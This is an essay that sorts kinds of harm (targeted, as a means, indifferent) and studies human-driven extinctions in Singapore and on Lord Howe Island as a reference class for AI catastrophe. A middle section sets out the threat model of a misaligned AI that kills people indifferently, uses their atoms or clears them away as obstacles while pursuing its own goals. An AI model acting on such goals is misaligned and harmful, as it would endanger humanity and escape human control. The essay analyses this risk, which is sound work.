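# Harm from indifferent optimizers: what human-driven extinctions suggest about AI catastrophe

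## Natural hazards, deliberate attacks and harm done in passing

An earthquake kills people without anyone deciding anything. In a massacre, the killers want their victims dead. When a landowner drains a marsh to grow wheat, the families who lived off its fish and birds may go hungry and some may die, although the landowner gained nothing from their deaths and perhaps never thought about them.

The earthquake is a natural hazard, meaning a source of harm with no agent behind it, and the massacre is a deliberate attack. The marsh is a case of indifferent harm, meaning harm that an agent causes while pursuing a goal that the victim's suffering or death does not serve. People have driven many species extinct through indifferent harm, mostly while farming, trading and building. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI expect it to endanger people in much the same way. If they are right, this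 matters for estimates of the death toll from an AI catastrophe, because forecasters often start from records of wars, pandemics and disasters, and those records mainly cover natural hazards and deliberate attacks.

Deliberate attacks come in two forms. In targeted harm, the agent aims to harm the victims, either as an end in itself or to remove an obstacle. Harm as a means comes from using the victims, as in hunting or forced labour.

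### A test for sorting cases

We can mostly tell these kinds of harm apart by asking whether the agent's plan would have gone just as well if the victims had never been there. Moral philosophers use a version of this test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) applies it to a runaway trolley. A bystander can divert the trolley from a track with five workers onto a track with one. The five would survive equally well if the man on the other track had escaped or had never existed, so the plan doesn't depend on his death. By contrast, a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to transplant the organs into five dying ones could not carry out the plan without that patient.

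If the plan would have gone worse without the victims, the agent was using them, and the case is harm as a means. If it would have gone better, the victims were in the way, and killing them to clear the way is targeted harm. If their absence would have made no difference, the harm is indifferent. (A massacre done out of pure hatred has no plan left once the victims are gone. That is targeted harm for its own sake.)

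The distinction between useful victims and inconvenient ones comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, whose *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) defends a version of the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, an agent may sometimes cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Quinn mainly distinguishes direct agency, in which the agent deliberately involves the victims because involving them furthers the plan, from indirect agency, in which the agent intends no such involvement or the harm comes from something else. Indifferent harm is close to indirect agency.

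Within direct agency, Quinn then separated "agency that benefits from the presence of the victim" from agency that "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". He suggested that exploiting people is harder to justify than eliminating them. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, points out that both kinds of agency use harm as a means in the ordinary sense, since killing a guard can be a means of getting through a door. The label "harm as a means" is used more narrowly here, only for cases where the victim is useful. Quinn ranked harms by how hard they are to justify, which has no bearing on how many people each kind can kill.

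Jeremy Bentham had drawn a related line two centuries before, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional, for Bentham, when the prospect of producing it was one of the links in the chain of causes that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person saw it coming and thought it likely, but the prospect was no link in that chain. His example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. Bentham runs through several versions of the story:

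- Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or saw no danger of it. The killing is unintentional.
- Tyrrel aims at the stag, sees that he is as likely to hit the king, and shoots anyway. The killing is obliquely intentional.
- Tyrrel kills the king out of hatred. The killing is directly intentional, and it is also the ultimate aim.
- Tyrrel kills the king in order to rob the body. The killing is directly intentional, but only as a step toward something else.

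The harm is targeted if Tyrrel kills the king out of hatred, and a means if he kills him to rob him. It is indifferent both in the oblique version, where Tyrrel foresees the death as a side effect, and in the version where he never thinks of the king. These last two cases differ a lot in blame but much less for the king, because in neither does his survival matter enough to Tyrrel to change the shot. So a developer who reads a survey of a valley's rare frogs and floods the valley anyway belongs in the same category as one who never ordered a survey.

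### Where the borders blur

The categories have no sharp boundaries. McMahan describes a series of cases, adapted from Amir Saemi and Philip Atkins, in which Victim can survive only by shooting Murderer. In the first, an innocent person stands behind Murderer, and the bullet goes through him and kills her too. In the next, she stands in front, so the bullet must pass through her first. In the last, Victim's gun is too weak for that, so he has to shoot her out of the way and then shoot Murderer. Victim's purpose is the same in each case, and the same person dies. Her death is a side effect in the first case and a step in his plan in the last, although only her position and the strength of the gun have changed.

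Another of McMahan's cases shows a limit of the sorting test. You are fleeing a killer across a narrow, wobbly bridge, and a hiker is standing on it. You might shake the bridge to tip her off, or just run, knowing that your running will shake her off. Either way, you would be better off if the bridge were empty, so the test alone does not distinguish the two acts. We also have to ask whether any step in the plan is there in order to harm her.

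However, the test handles well a problem that has troubled accounts based on intention. Jonathan Bennett argued that a bomber who attacks civilians to force a surrender need not intend their deaths, because the plan requires only that they seem dead until the war ends. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that agents could describe their aims so narrowly that almost no killing would count as intended. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's version, in which trapped cavers dynamite a fat man who is blocking the exit and then claim they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Asking about the victims' presence avoids most of this problem. The bomber's plan needs civilians in the city, whatever the bomber claims to intend, while the cavers would have walked out if the fat man had not been there.

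Sorting cases by whether the harm feels intentional could also mislead. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a programme that will harm the environment and says he does not care about the harm, only about profit. Most said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, most said that he did not help it intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such results suggest that disapproval influences judgements of intention. The sorting test gives the same answer in both stories because the chairman is equally indifferent in each.

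Real cases mix motives and change over time. Investors drained the English Fens in the seventeenth century for farmland, and the harm to people who lived by fishing and fowling was at first a by-product. Those commoners became an obstacle when they began breaking the new banks. Iraq's government drained the Mesopotamian marshes in the 1990s largely to drive out people it associated with the 1991 uprising, so the harm was targeted from the start. The Fens pattern is probably more important, because victims who can fight back may not stay irrelevant to the plan for long.

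### Extinctions under the test

Hunters who wiped out a species usually had a use for it. Sailors killed the great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, for meat, oil and feathers, and in 1844 fishermen killed the last confirmed breeding pair on an island off Iceland for a dealer in specimens. Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the dugong, lasted only 27 years after the naturalist Georg Steller found it in 1741, because crews on fur-hunting voyages lived on its meat. Hunters who need a species have some reason to want prey left for next year, but in these cases that reason was far too weak, and the great auk's rarity pushed up its price.

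Bounty killing is targeted harm. Tasmanian sheep farmers blamed their losses on the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator about the size of a large dog, and the Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. Farmers may well have overestimated how many sheep thylacines took, but the killing still counts as targeted because the classification depends on the plan as the farmers understood it, and they expected sheep farming to go better without thylacines.

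Habitat loss is mostly indifferent harm. A farmer who clears a forest for maize gets the same harvest whether or not the forest held a snail found nowhere else. Most harm from introduced species is indifferent too, since a shipowner is paid the same whether or not the island where the ship's rats come ashore has ground-nesting birds.

Even deliberately introducing a species can do indifferent harm. In the 1970s officials in French Polynesia released the predatory rosy wolfsnail to control the giant African snail, a crop pest. The wolfsnail ate the native *Partula* tree snails, which had no part in the plan, and drove dozens of their species extinct.

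### Who counts as the optimizer

An optimizer is a person, institution or machine that searches for actions that raise some measure, and keeps the ones that work. A farmer tries a new seed or field, watches the yield, and plants more of whatever did well. Firms do this with profit, and competition closes many of the firms that do it badly. A state may do it with tax revenue, grain deliveries or territory. The word applies loosely, because none of them finds the best possible action and they often stop at one that is good enough. But they do keep searching, year after year, and the measure they use leaves things out, as a farmer's yield figure leaves out snails.

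A rat that eats a seabird's egg uses the bird as food, so if the rat were the agent, this would be harm as a means. The shipowner is the better choice of agent, because the shipowner's search for profitable voyages brought the rat to the island, and a different decision could have kept it away. The rat is a by-product of shipping, and so is a fungus that travels in a crate of live frogs. Natural selection also searches and keeps what works, and it made rats good at finding eggs, but it is a worse choice of agent because it did not put them on ships.

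### From gorillas to machines

The best-known statement of the AI version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal could be dangerous without robot armies or hatred of people, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, he again argued that an AI whose only goal is making paperclips does not hate anyone, but that if it left people alive it would give up whatever else their atoms could have made.

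Applied strictly, the sorting test complicates the usual reading of the atoms line as a picture of indifferent harm. An AI that takes people apart for their material is using them, if only as a tiny and replaceable part of its supply. An AI that removes people because they occupy land it wants is clearing an obstacle. In the purely indifferent case, the AI builds, mines and heats the planet for its own purposes, and people die because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to keep the planet habitable.

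Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, observed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Butterick's *Domination* quotes Russell's statement that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The comparison is about power and leaves open how the harm would come about. Gorillas suffer both from hunters who eat them and from people who clear their forests with no interest in gorillas.

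Butterick goes further and expects a dominating AI to be as indifferent to people as a tornado is to houses. The comparison is apt about feelings, but unlike a tornado, an optimizer looks for ways around obstacles.

This report examines the claim that a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend) could kill very large numbers of people as a side effect of pursuing those goals, much as building farms and ports wipes out species. Researchers dispute whether it would. If the claim holds, past wars and disasters may be a poor guide to the death toll.

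### Casualty tails, base rates and reference classes

To see why, it helps to have some numbers. Suppose a catalogue lists 1,000 disasters over a century:

| Deaths per event | Number of events | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 90,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

The typical event kills 100 people, but one event in a thousand accounts for 27 percent of all the deaths. In this catalogue's casualty tail, made up of the rare, very large events, the chance that an event kills at least $x$ people is $100/x$ at each size in the table. If the same formula held for ten million deaths, far beyond anything on the list, the chance that an event kills at least that many would be 1 in 100,000, or about 1 percent per century at 1,000 events a century. This estimate depends heavily on the slope of the tail. With $(100/x)^{1.25}$ in place of $100/x$,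 the chance per century falls to about 1 in 1,800.

A base rate is a starting probability that a forecaster takes from past cases, such as the 1 in 1,000 chance that an event in this catalogue kills 100,000 people. The past cases are the reference class, and the forecaster has to judge them similar enough to the new one. If the slow collapse of a river fishery killed 5,000 people a year over the same century, the total would be 500,000 deaths, more than in the whole catalogue. The catalogue might omit all of them because the collapse had no specific date, and fitting the tail more carefully would not correct the omission.

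Estimates of the risk from AI can depend mostly on the choice of reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff assembled several such classes for the risk from superhuman AI over fifty years. One consists of known threats to human survival, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, and its weighted average chance of human extinction is 0.00539 percent. Another is the share of existing species that die out when a much more capable species arrives. Its weighted average is 6.69 percent, more than a thousand times as high, with individual estimates ranging from zero to 67 percent.

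Critics call this sort of exercise reference-class tennis, because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which class a high or low estimate depends on. Here, a high estimate of extinction risk depends on what people have done to animals. But that class mixes large mammals that vanished soon after humans arrived, many of them probably hunted, with island birds lost to invasive mammals, so its average is a poor guide to indifferent harm alone.

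## Cleared forests in Singapore

Singapore comes closer to a pure case of indifferent harm. Forest covered almost the whole island in 1819, when the British founded a trading port there. Over the next two centuries, people cleared nearly all of it for crops and then for a city. For most of the forest's species, the harm was a side effect. The island also has one of the most detailed biological records in the tropics, so researchers can estimate how many species it lost, including some that vanished before anyone recorded them.

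Many of the species Singapore lost, including tigers, survive elsewhere in Asia, so these local extinctions add little to the global extinction rate.

### Gambier, rubber and housing

Most of the early clearing was for gambier, a shrub whose boiled leaves yield an extract rich in tannins. People in the region chewed the extract with betel. In the 1830s, people in England also began buying it to tan leather and dye cloth, and planting boomed. Chia (2021), in *Deforestation in 19th-century Singapore*, puts the number of plantations at about 20 in 1819 and more than 540 by 1855. The planters, mostly Chinese, also grew pepper, which they fertilised with the boiled gambier leaves.

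Gambier exhausted the soil in about 15 years, and the planters then moved on and cleared more forest. Boiling the leaves took so much firewood that each plantation also stripped an area of forest about its own size. So although gambier covered less than a fifth of the island at its peak, abandoned land covered a third of the island by 1859. According to *Urban Forestry in Singapore*, primary forest was down to about 64 percent by 1848, and a survey in the early 1880s found only 7 percent of the island forested. *The Vegetation in the Nature Reserves of Singapore* (Corlett 1997) quotes the surveyor's description of isolated patches, the largest about 10 hectares, separated by waste grassland.

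Different people gained at each step. *From Gambier to Pepper* (Pwee, 2021) describes how the merchant Seah Eu Chin bought a stretch of land nearly 13 kilometres long in 1835 and became known as the Gambier King. British tanners and dyers got tannin from gambier, and thousands of immigrants got work. Rubber, used for car tyres and electrical insulation, followed around 1900, and by 1912 two London companies held over 12,000 acres for shareholders who wanted dividends. From 1923 the government took some of that land for a naval base. After the Second World War a successor company built low-cost houses on old plantations for residents of the growing city.

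Colonial officials tried to keep some forest, and by 1886 they had marked out 12 reserves (Goh 2018, *When Tigers Used to Roam*). But the timber grew slowly and earned little, so the government cut the budget in the 1890s, and by 1936 it had revoked every reserve except Bukit Timah. It judged the reserves largely by revenue, which rare orchids did not increase.

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who collected insects at Bukit Timah in 1854, predicted that plantations would soon strip the island of forest and that "countless tribes of interesting insects" would become extinct. In Bentham's terms, planters who knew of such warnings and kept clearing caused obliquely intentional harm.

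The trees fit the category of indifferent harm less well, because planters burned them as fuel and also needed them off the land. People hunted birds and deer. Tigers began attacking workers as plantations replaced their prey and cover, and the government paid rewards for killing them until hunters shot the last wild one in 1930. The indifferent harm fell on the orchids, butterflies and other species that nobody was trying to use or remove.

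Clearing the forests may have harmed people too. During the drought of 1873, the wells nearly ran dry, the poor drank from canals, and cholera killed at least 448 people. Chia blames the clearing of forests and swamps for much of the water shortage, but an official inquiry in 1879 found no marked fall in rainfall, and the waterworks were poor. It is therefore hard to say how many of the deaths to attribute to gambier farming.

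### Counting species that no one recorded

In *Catastrophic extinctions follow deforestation in Singapore*, Brook, Sodhi and Ng (2003) examined species records from the island, which had lost more than 95 percent of its habitat over 183 years. Grist reported their finding that 881 of 3,196 recorded species, or 28 percent, had disappeared.

That count misses any species that died out before a naturalist found it. To allow for these, Brook's team assumed that Singapore had once held the species found in similar habitats in neighbouring Peninsular Malaysia, which raised the estimated loss to 73 percent. But Singapore has only about 1 percent of the peninsula's area, and a small area doesn't hold all the species of a large one, so some of the "lost" species had probably never lived there.

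Chisholm, Kristensen and colleagues (2023), in *Two centuries of biodiversity discovery and loss in Singapore*, instead estimated the unrecorded losses from Singapore's own records. They compiled more than 50,000 records of over 3,000 species in 10 groups. As a simplified example of this kind of estimate, suppose naturalists know 100 species in 1900, and 10 of these die out by 1950. They then discover 18 more, and no others remain to be found. If unknown species died out at the same 10 percent rate as known ones, there were originally 20 unknown species and 2 died out undiscovered, which brings the total loss to 12 of 120 species.

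An earlier study of birds, *A robust nonparametric method for quantifying undetected extinctions* (Chisholm, Giam and colleagues, 2016), started from 195 recorded species, of which 58 had died out. It estimated that another 9.6 had died out without being recorded, for a total loss of 33 percent.

The 2023 estimate for all groups together was 37 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 42. Part of the improvement came from using every sighting of a species instead of the usual first and last. Seventy years without a sighting is stronger evidence of extinction for a bird that people used to see every year than for an orchid that collectors found twice. Barry Brook, who edited the paper for the journal, told Mongabay that he agreed with the new approach (*Singapore biodiversity loss is bad but not as bad as previous estimate*, 2023).

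So 37 percent is the better estimate, though it may be somewhat low. Rare species are harder to find and more likely to die out, so unrecorded species probably went extinct at a higher rate than recorded ones. Losses also varied widely between groups. Singapore lost more than two thirds of its orchids and nearly 60 percent of its large mammals, but has no recorded amphibian extinctions, which puzzled the researchers.

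### What the loss of area predicts

Ecologists often lack records like Singapore's, so they estimate extinctions from the area of habitat lost. When they count species in larger and larger areas, the number tends to follow

$$S = cA^z$$

where $S$ is the number of species, $A$ is the area, $c$ depends on the region and the group of species, and $z$ sets how quickly the count rises with area. Many studies find or assume a $z$ of about 0.25. If habitat shrinks from $A_0$ to $A_1$, the constant $c$ cancels and the share of species that remains is

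$$\frac{S_1}{S_0} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_0}\right)^z$$

Losing 95 percent of a forest leaves 0.05 of its area. If $z = 0.25$, the fraction of species remaining is $0.05^{0.25} \approx 0.47$, so about 53 percent disappear. If $z = 0.15$, about 36 percent disappear.

| Forest lost | Species lost if z = 0.15 | Species lost if z = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% |
| 95% | 36% | 53% |
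| 99% | 50% | 68% |

Clearing the last few percent of the forest eliminates far more species than clearing the first half. Brook and colleagues also found that reserves covering 0.25 percent of Singapore's land held over half of its remaining native biodiversity, which fits this pattern.

The 37 percent estimate almost matches the formula at $z = 0.15$, but this is weak evidence for the formula because nobody fixed $z$ in advance. The match also depends on what counts as forest. Corlett put the surviving primary forest at roughly 280 hectares, about half a percent of the island, with another 1,560 hectares of regrown forest in the reserves. If only primary forest counts, forest loss is at least 99 percent, and matching the 37 percent estimate requires a $z$ of about 0.10. Matching the older 73 percent estimate would require a $z$ of about 0.44 at 95 percent forest loss, which is far above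 the usual value.

He and Hubbell (2011), in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*, argued that running the species-area curve backwards predicts too many extinctions. A survey records a species when the first individual is found, but clearing eliminates the species only when the last one is destroyed, which generally takes more area. For example, if a strip of forest is divided into 100 plots and a tree species grows only in plots 3 and 80, a surveyor who starts at plot 1 finds it in plot 3, but someone clearing from the same end does not wipe it out until plot 80.

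In a comment on the paper, Axelsen, Roll and colleagues (2013) defended the backward method. A simple argument supports them, since a species is lost exactly when it is absent from the remaining forest, and the number lost therefore equals the original total minus the number in the remnant. In the strip, clearing plots 1 to 95 leaves five plots, and the survivors are the species found in those five. The estimate goes wrong when the curve comes from compact survey blocks and the remnant has a different shape. Scattered patches usually contain more species at first than a single block of the same total area, because they are spread over more places.

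He and Hubbell defended their result in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*. The word "always" still looks too strong, and rpg (2011), in *Species-area relationships don't overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*, complained that one step in their proof was a numerical check. But He and Hubbell were right that the shape of the clearing matters. He, Yang and Hubbell (2012), in *Estimating species extinction rates*, also specified that the backward method estimates imminent extinctions, not the later ones that clearing has made inevitable. The dispute therefore matters less for Singapore, where the counts cover two centuries of losses.

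### Losses that arrive late

Extinction debt means species that are still alive but that researchers expect to die out because of habitat lost earlier. The ecologist David Tilman and colleagues introduced the term in 1994, in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, with a model of species spread across many patches of habitat. For the species that wins every contest for space, the share of patches it occupies, $p$, changes as

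$$\frac{dp}{dt} = cp(1 - D - p) - mp$$

Here $c$ is the rate at which each occupied patch sends out colonists (not the $c$ of the species-area formula), $m$ is the rate at which local populations die out, and $D$ is the share of patches destroyed. Colonists land at random, and those that land on destroyed patches fail to start a new population. The share of patches occupied settles at $p = 1 - D - m/c$ if that number is positive, and otherwise falls to zero.

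A species with $c = 0.1$ and $m = 0.08$ per year occupies 20 percent of patches in untouched forest. If people destroy 30 percent of the patches at random, it still occupies 14 percent of the original total the next day, and a surveyor might well call it common. But its equilibrium share, $1 - 0.3 - 0.8$, is now negative, so it will eventually die out, though it would take nearly two centuries to shrink to one patch in a hundred. In Tilman's model, the strongest competitors can be among the first to die out because they tend to spread slowly.

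Singapore's birds show a delay of this kind. Most of the rainforest was cleared in the middle and late nineteenth century, yet Castelletta, Sodhi and Subaraj (2000), in *Heavy Extinctions of Forest Avifauna in Singapore*, found that 65 of 203 daytime bird species disappeared between 1923 and 1998, and that 61 of them depended on forest. (Their species list differs from the one in the later bird study, so the totals don't match.) Corlett observed that extinctions continued after the forest had begun to grow back. New pressures such as building caused some of these later losses, so not all of them were extinction debt.

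The delay can be much shorter in small remnants. Gibson and colleagues (2013) found that native small mammals almost disappeared from forest fragments under 10 hectares within 5 years, and from fragments of 10 to 56 hectares within 25. They estimated that half the species in such fragments die out in about 14 years, although an invasive rat probably sped up the losses.

Trees are at the other extreme, because they can outlive the conditions they need to reproduce. *High Genetic Diversity in a Potentially Vulnerable Tropical Tree Species* reports that one tree species in Singapore had kept its genetic diversity despite extreme habitat loss. But many of the large fruit-eating animals that carried seeds are gone, and Corlett thought this partly explained why primary-forest trees rarely spread into the regrown forest. Extinctions have levelled off for most groups, according to Mongabay, so many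 of the delayed extinctions may already have happened. I expect most of the remaining ones to be trees.

### Buyers far from the forest

Most English buyers of gambier-tanned leather never saw the forest that was cut for fuel to boil the gambier, and trade now separates buyers from deforestation in this way across the world. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove of Princeton University tried to measure the effect on forest species. According to a World Economic Forum (2025) summary, they combined satellite maps of deforestation, trade data and maps of where species live, covering 24 mostly rich countries and more than 7,500 forest-dependent species from 2001 to 2015. They estimated how much of each species' range was lost to deforestation, and traced part of that loss through crop and timber exports to the importing countries.

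EcoWatch reported that imports by the 24 countries accounted for just over 13 percent of the range that forest-dependent vertebrates lost worldwide. On average, a country's effect abroad was 15 times its effect at home. The United States accounted for about 3 percent, according to Mongabay's *Rich nations fuel global biodiversity loss at disproportionate scale, study finds* (2025). These figures measure lost range, and a species can lose much of its range without going extinct.

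The weak step is assigning cleared land to a particular export. The original study had named vanilla exports as a major cause of biodiversity loss in Madagascar. Wageningen University & Research's *Vanilla and biodiversity loss* (2026) describes a criticism of the study, led by Dominic Martin and published in *Nature* in April 2026. Martin's team argued that the main cause is rice, which small farmers grow for a few years on cleared land before moving on. Vanilla grows only in the north-east, usually under shade trees and often on land that farmers had already cleared. Wyss Academy's *Getting the diagnosis right* (2026) points out that vanilla can therefore affect only a small part of the range of species that live throughout eastern Madagascar.

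*Nature* published the Princeton team's response, *Reply to: Overestimating outsourced biodiversity loss may misguide policy* (2026), alongside the criticism. The objection about vanilla looks strong because it is based on where the crop grows. It weakens the broader finding that imports drive forest loss abroad much less, and Martin's university itself lists cocoa, soy and palm oil as well-established causes of such loss.

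Losing its forest harms a lemur equally whether the land goes to rice or vanilla, but anyone trying to prevent that loss needs to know which crop is responsible. If Martin is right, Europeans who gave up Malagasy vanilla would save little forest, and might lead farmers who lost that income to clear more land for rice.

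## The rats that reached Lord Howe Island in 1918

In June 1918, black rats came ashore from a steamer that had run aground at Lord Howe Island, about 600 kilometres off the east coast of Australia. Within about ten years, five kinds of native bird had died out there. A single accident was enough to cause these extinctions, whereas a forest in Madagascar shrinks only while someone keeps clearing it.

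### A steamer on the reef

The ship was the *Makambo*, sailing from the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu) to Sydney. It stopped at the island for a few hours and left in the early evening of 14 June. About fifteen minutes later it should have turned to avoid a reef, but the captain was lying unconscious on the bridge and nobody gave the order, so the ship ran aground. According to Papers Past's *Captain Paints and Ship Runs Ashore* (1918), a newspaper report on the official enquiry, one passenger fell into the water and drowned as the crew loaded the lifeboat. The ship floated off with the tide but was leaking badly, so the crew beached it for repairs. It left for Sydney on 24 June, which gave the rats on board ten days to get ashore.

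The rats reached plague numbers within two years (Nixon and Harper 2025, *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project*). In 1921, *Tragedy of Lord Howe Island* (Papers Past) reported that islanders had recently cleared a thicket and killed over 12,000 rats.

Coyne (2023), in *Ferals*, describes the loss of five kinds of bird. The Tasman starling had been the most common bird on the island and was still common in 1914. Coyne dates its extinction to 1918, which seems too soon for rats that landed that June and may only be the year of the last sighting. The Lord Howe thrush was gone by 1924 and the grey fantail by about 1928, when the gerygone, a small songbird, was last recorded. The robust white-eye, once abundant, disappeared within ten years of the rats' arrival. The thrush and the fantail were local subspecies, although official counts list all five birds as species. The rats probably also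 wiped out at least 13 invertebrate species and two plants.

The timing is good evidence that the rats wiped out these birds. People had lived on the island since the 1830s and mice since about 1860, yet several of the species were still common when the *Makambo* ran aground.

A sixth bird, the island's own owl, died out partly because people tried to get rid of the rats. Between 1922 and 1930 they released three other kinds of owl to hunt them. This failed, but the new owls seem to have competed with the native one, which was probably already losing eggs and chicks to rats. The rats had also killed off the island's large stick insects, which may have been one of the native owl's main foods.

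People had driven other birds extinct on Lord Howe before the rats came. According to Lord Howe Island Museum's *Extinct Birds*, visiting sailors hunted a flightless swamphen and a pigeon to extinction for food, and by 1869 islanders had exterminated a parakeet that damaged their crops. Killing the swamphen and the pigeon was harm as a means, and killing the parakeet was targeted harm. But the thrush was neither useful to the *Makambo*'s owner nor in the way, so the harm to it was indifferent.

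### Why the birds were defenceless

The only native land mammals on Lord Howe were two species of small bat. None of its birds had evolved alongside a mammal that climbs to a nest at night and eats the eggs. Where such predators live, birds that hide their nests well or choose sites out of reach raise more young, so these habits spread. On an island without such predators, the habits bring no benefit and may disappear over many generations. The first crews to land, in 1788, found birds so tame that the men could knock down as many as they wanted with sticks.

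The rats finished off whole species because the birds were defenceless and because rats eat almost anything. A predator that ate only starlings would have run short of food as starlings grew scarce, and the last few pairs might have bred undisturbed. *Lord Howe Island plants likely to recover now feral rats are gone* (Scimex, 2026) reports that rats heavily damaged the seeds and fruit of 21 of the 27 native plants researchers studied on the island. With so much other food, the rats stayed numerous however rare any one bird species became.

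The birds also had nowhere to go. Two seabirds that used to nest on the main island were left breeding only on Balls Pyramid, a bare rock pinnacle 24 kilometres away. Still, it would have been hard to predict which species would survive, since the flightless Lord Howe woodhen outlasted the starling.

### Predators on other islands

Other islands show a similar pattern. *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) compared 220 islands and found that a bird species was more likely to have vanished from an island if more kinds of predatory mammal had become established there after European colonisation. Islands that received many predators probably also had more settlers clearing land, which could explain some of the correlation. However, the link was stronger for birds found only on islands, as one would expect if inexperience with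 predators was the cause.

They also found that the share of an island's birds now under threat is unrelated to how many of these predators it has. They suggest that this is because the most vulnerable birds have already died out. If so, rats that have caused no extinctions on an island for decades may already have wiped out every species they could.

In 2016 Tim Doherty and colleagues counted the species worldwide that introduced predatory mammals had helped drive extinct over the past 500 years. Deakin University's *Invasive predators* reports 87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles, or 58 percent of the known extinctions in those groups. Rodents contributed to 75 of these extinctions and cats to 63.

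The claim that a predator had a part in an extinction can rest on thin evidence. In *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, Wallach and Lundgren (2025) checked the records of Australia's mammals. For 44 percent of the populations they checked for foxes, and 20 percent of those they checked for cats, the records did not confirm that the animals had disappeared after the predator arrived. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, a reply by other ecologists, rejects the review's data and analysis and maintains that several lines of evidence implicate cats and foxes in most of the extinctions. This dispute does little to weaken the case against rats on Lord Howe, because it concerns a continent where many things changed at once, whereas the date the rats reached the island is known almost to the day.

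The broadest count comes from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 37,000 species that people have established outside their native range. Studies have found harm from about 3,500 of them, and these have contributed to 60 percent of recorded extinctions. Of the extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause, 90 percent were on islands.

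### Birds that no one described

These counts leave out birds that vanished before anyone wrote about them. Polynesian voyagers brought a smaller rat to Norfolk Island, north-east of Lord Howe, about 800 years ago. Coyne cites researchers who think the rat probably wiped out several small ground birds there that left no record.

In Singapore, Chisholm and colleagues could estimate unrecorded losses from two centuries of sightings. For most Pacific islands the only evidence is bones, and the number of extinct species that turn up depends on how hard people have looked. Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, tried to correct for this. They took 69 archipelagos that people had settled before 1500, counted the extinct birds known from fossils in each, and used the number of publications on local fossils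 as a measure of research effort. Then they fitted a model of the form

$$\ln(F + 1) = a + bR + \dots$$

where $F$ is the number of extinct birds known from fossils and $R$ is the research effort, on a suitable scale. The dots stand for other traits of the archipelago, such as when people arrived, how isolated it is and whether it has native rodents. Birds that evolved alongside native rodents tend to suffer less from introduced ones.

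Next they asked how many extinct birds each archipelago would have yielded if researchers had studied it as thoroughly as New Zealand. They chose New Zealand because its list of extinct birds is probably complete. Its last fossil species turned up in 2009, by which time there were 343 relevant publications. Keeping everything else fixed, the estimated total $T$ for an archipelago is given by

$$T + 1 = (F + 1)\,e^{b(R_{NZ} - R)}$$

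Suppose fossil hunters have found three extinct bird species in an archipelago and, under the model, New Zealand's level of search effort would double $F + 1$. Then $T + 1 = 8$, so the total is seven and four are still undiscovered. In the actual model, $b$ varies with land area because larger archipelagos take more searching. Cooke's team also rejected any estimate that gave an archipelago more bird species than a continental area of the same size and climate would hold.

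Across all 69 archipelagos, this came to 788 undiscovered bird extinctions. Adding the extinctions known worldwide from fossils and written records gave a total of 1,430 since about 126,000 years ago (95 percent credible interval 1,327 to 1,544), or about one bird species in nine. The Pacific accounts for 61 percent of the total.

The interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty within one model. Cooke and colleagues' second model gave 935 undiscovered extinctions, outside the first model's interval of 685 to 900. They rejected a third after almost a quarter of its estimates put more than 1,000 undiscovered extinctions in a single archipelago. The chosen model explained 42 percent of the variation in known fossil extinctions on archipelagos left out of the fitting. But they also assumed that no bird died out unnoticed on a continent or after written records began, and both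 assumptions lower the total. More than a thousand extinctions seems likely, but 1,430 could easily be off by a few hundred.

The losses peaked around 1300, after people first reached New Zealand, Hawaii and the Marquesas. This date depends on another assumption, that three quarters of an archipelago's extinctions came within 200 years of settlement, as seems to have happened in New Zealand. Settlers there and elsewhere brought rats, but they also hunted birds and burned forest. The estimate does not separate these causes, so it is a poor measure of indifferent harm alone.

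### Harm that no longer needed ships

The *Makambo*'s owner wanted to get passengers and cargo to Sydney. After the ship left the island, nothing the owner did affected the thrush.

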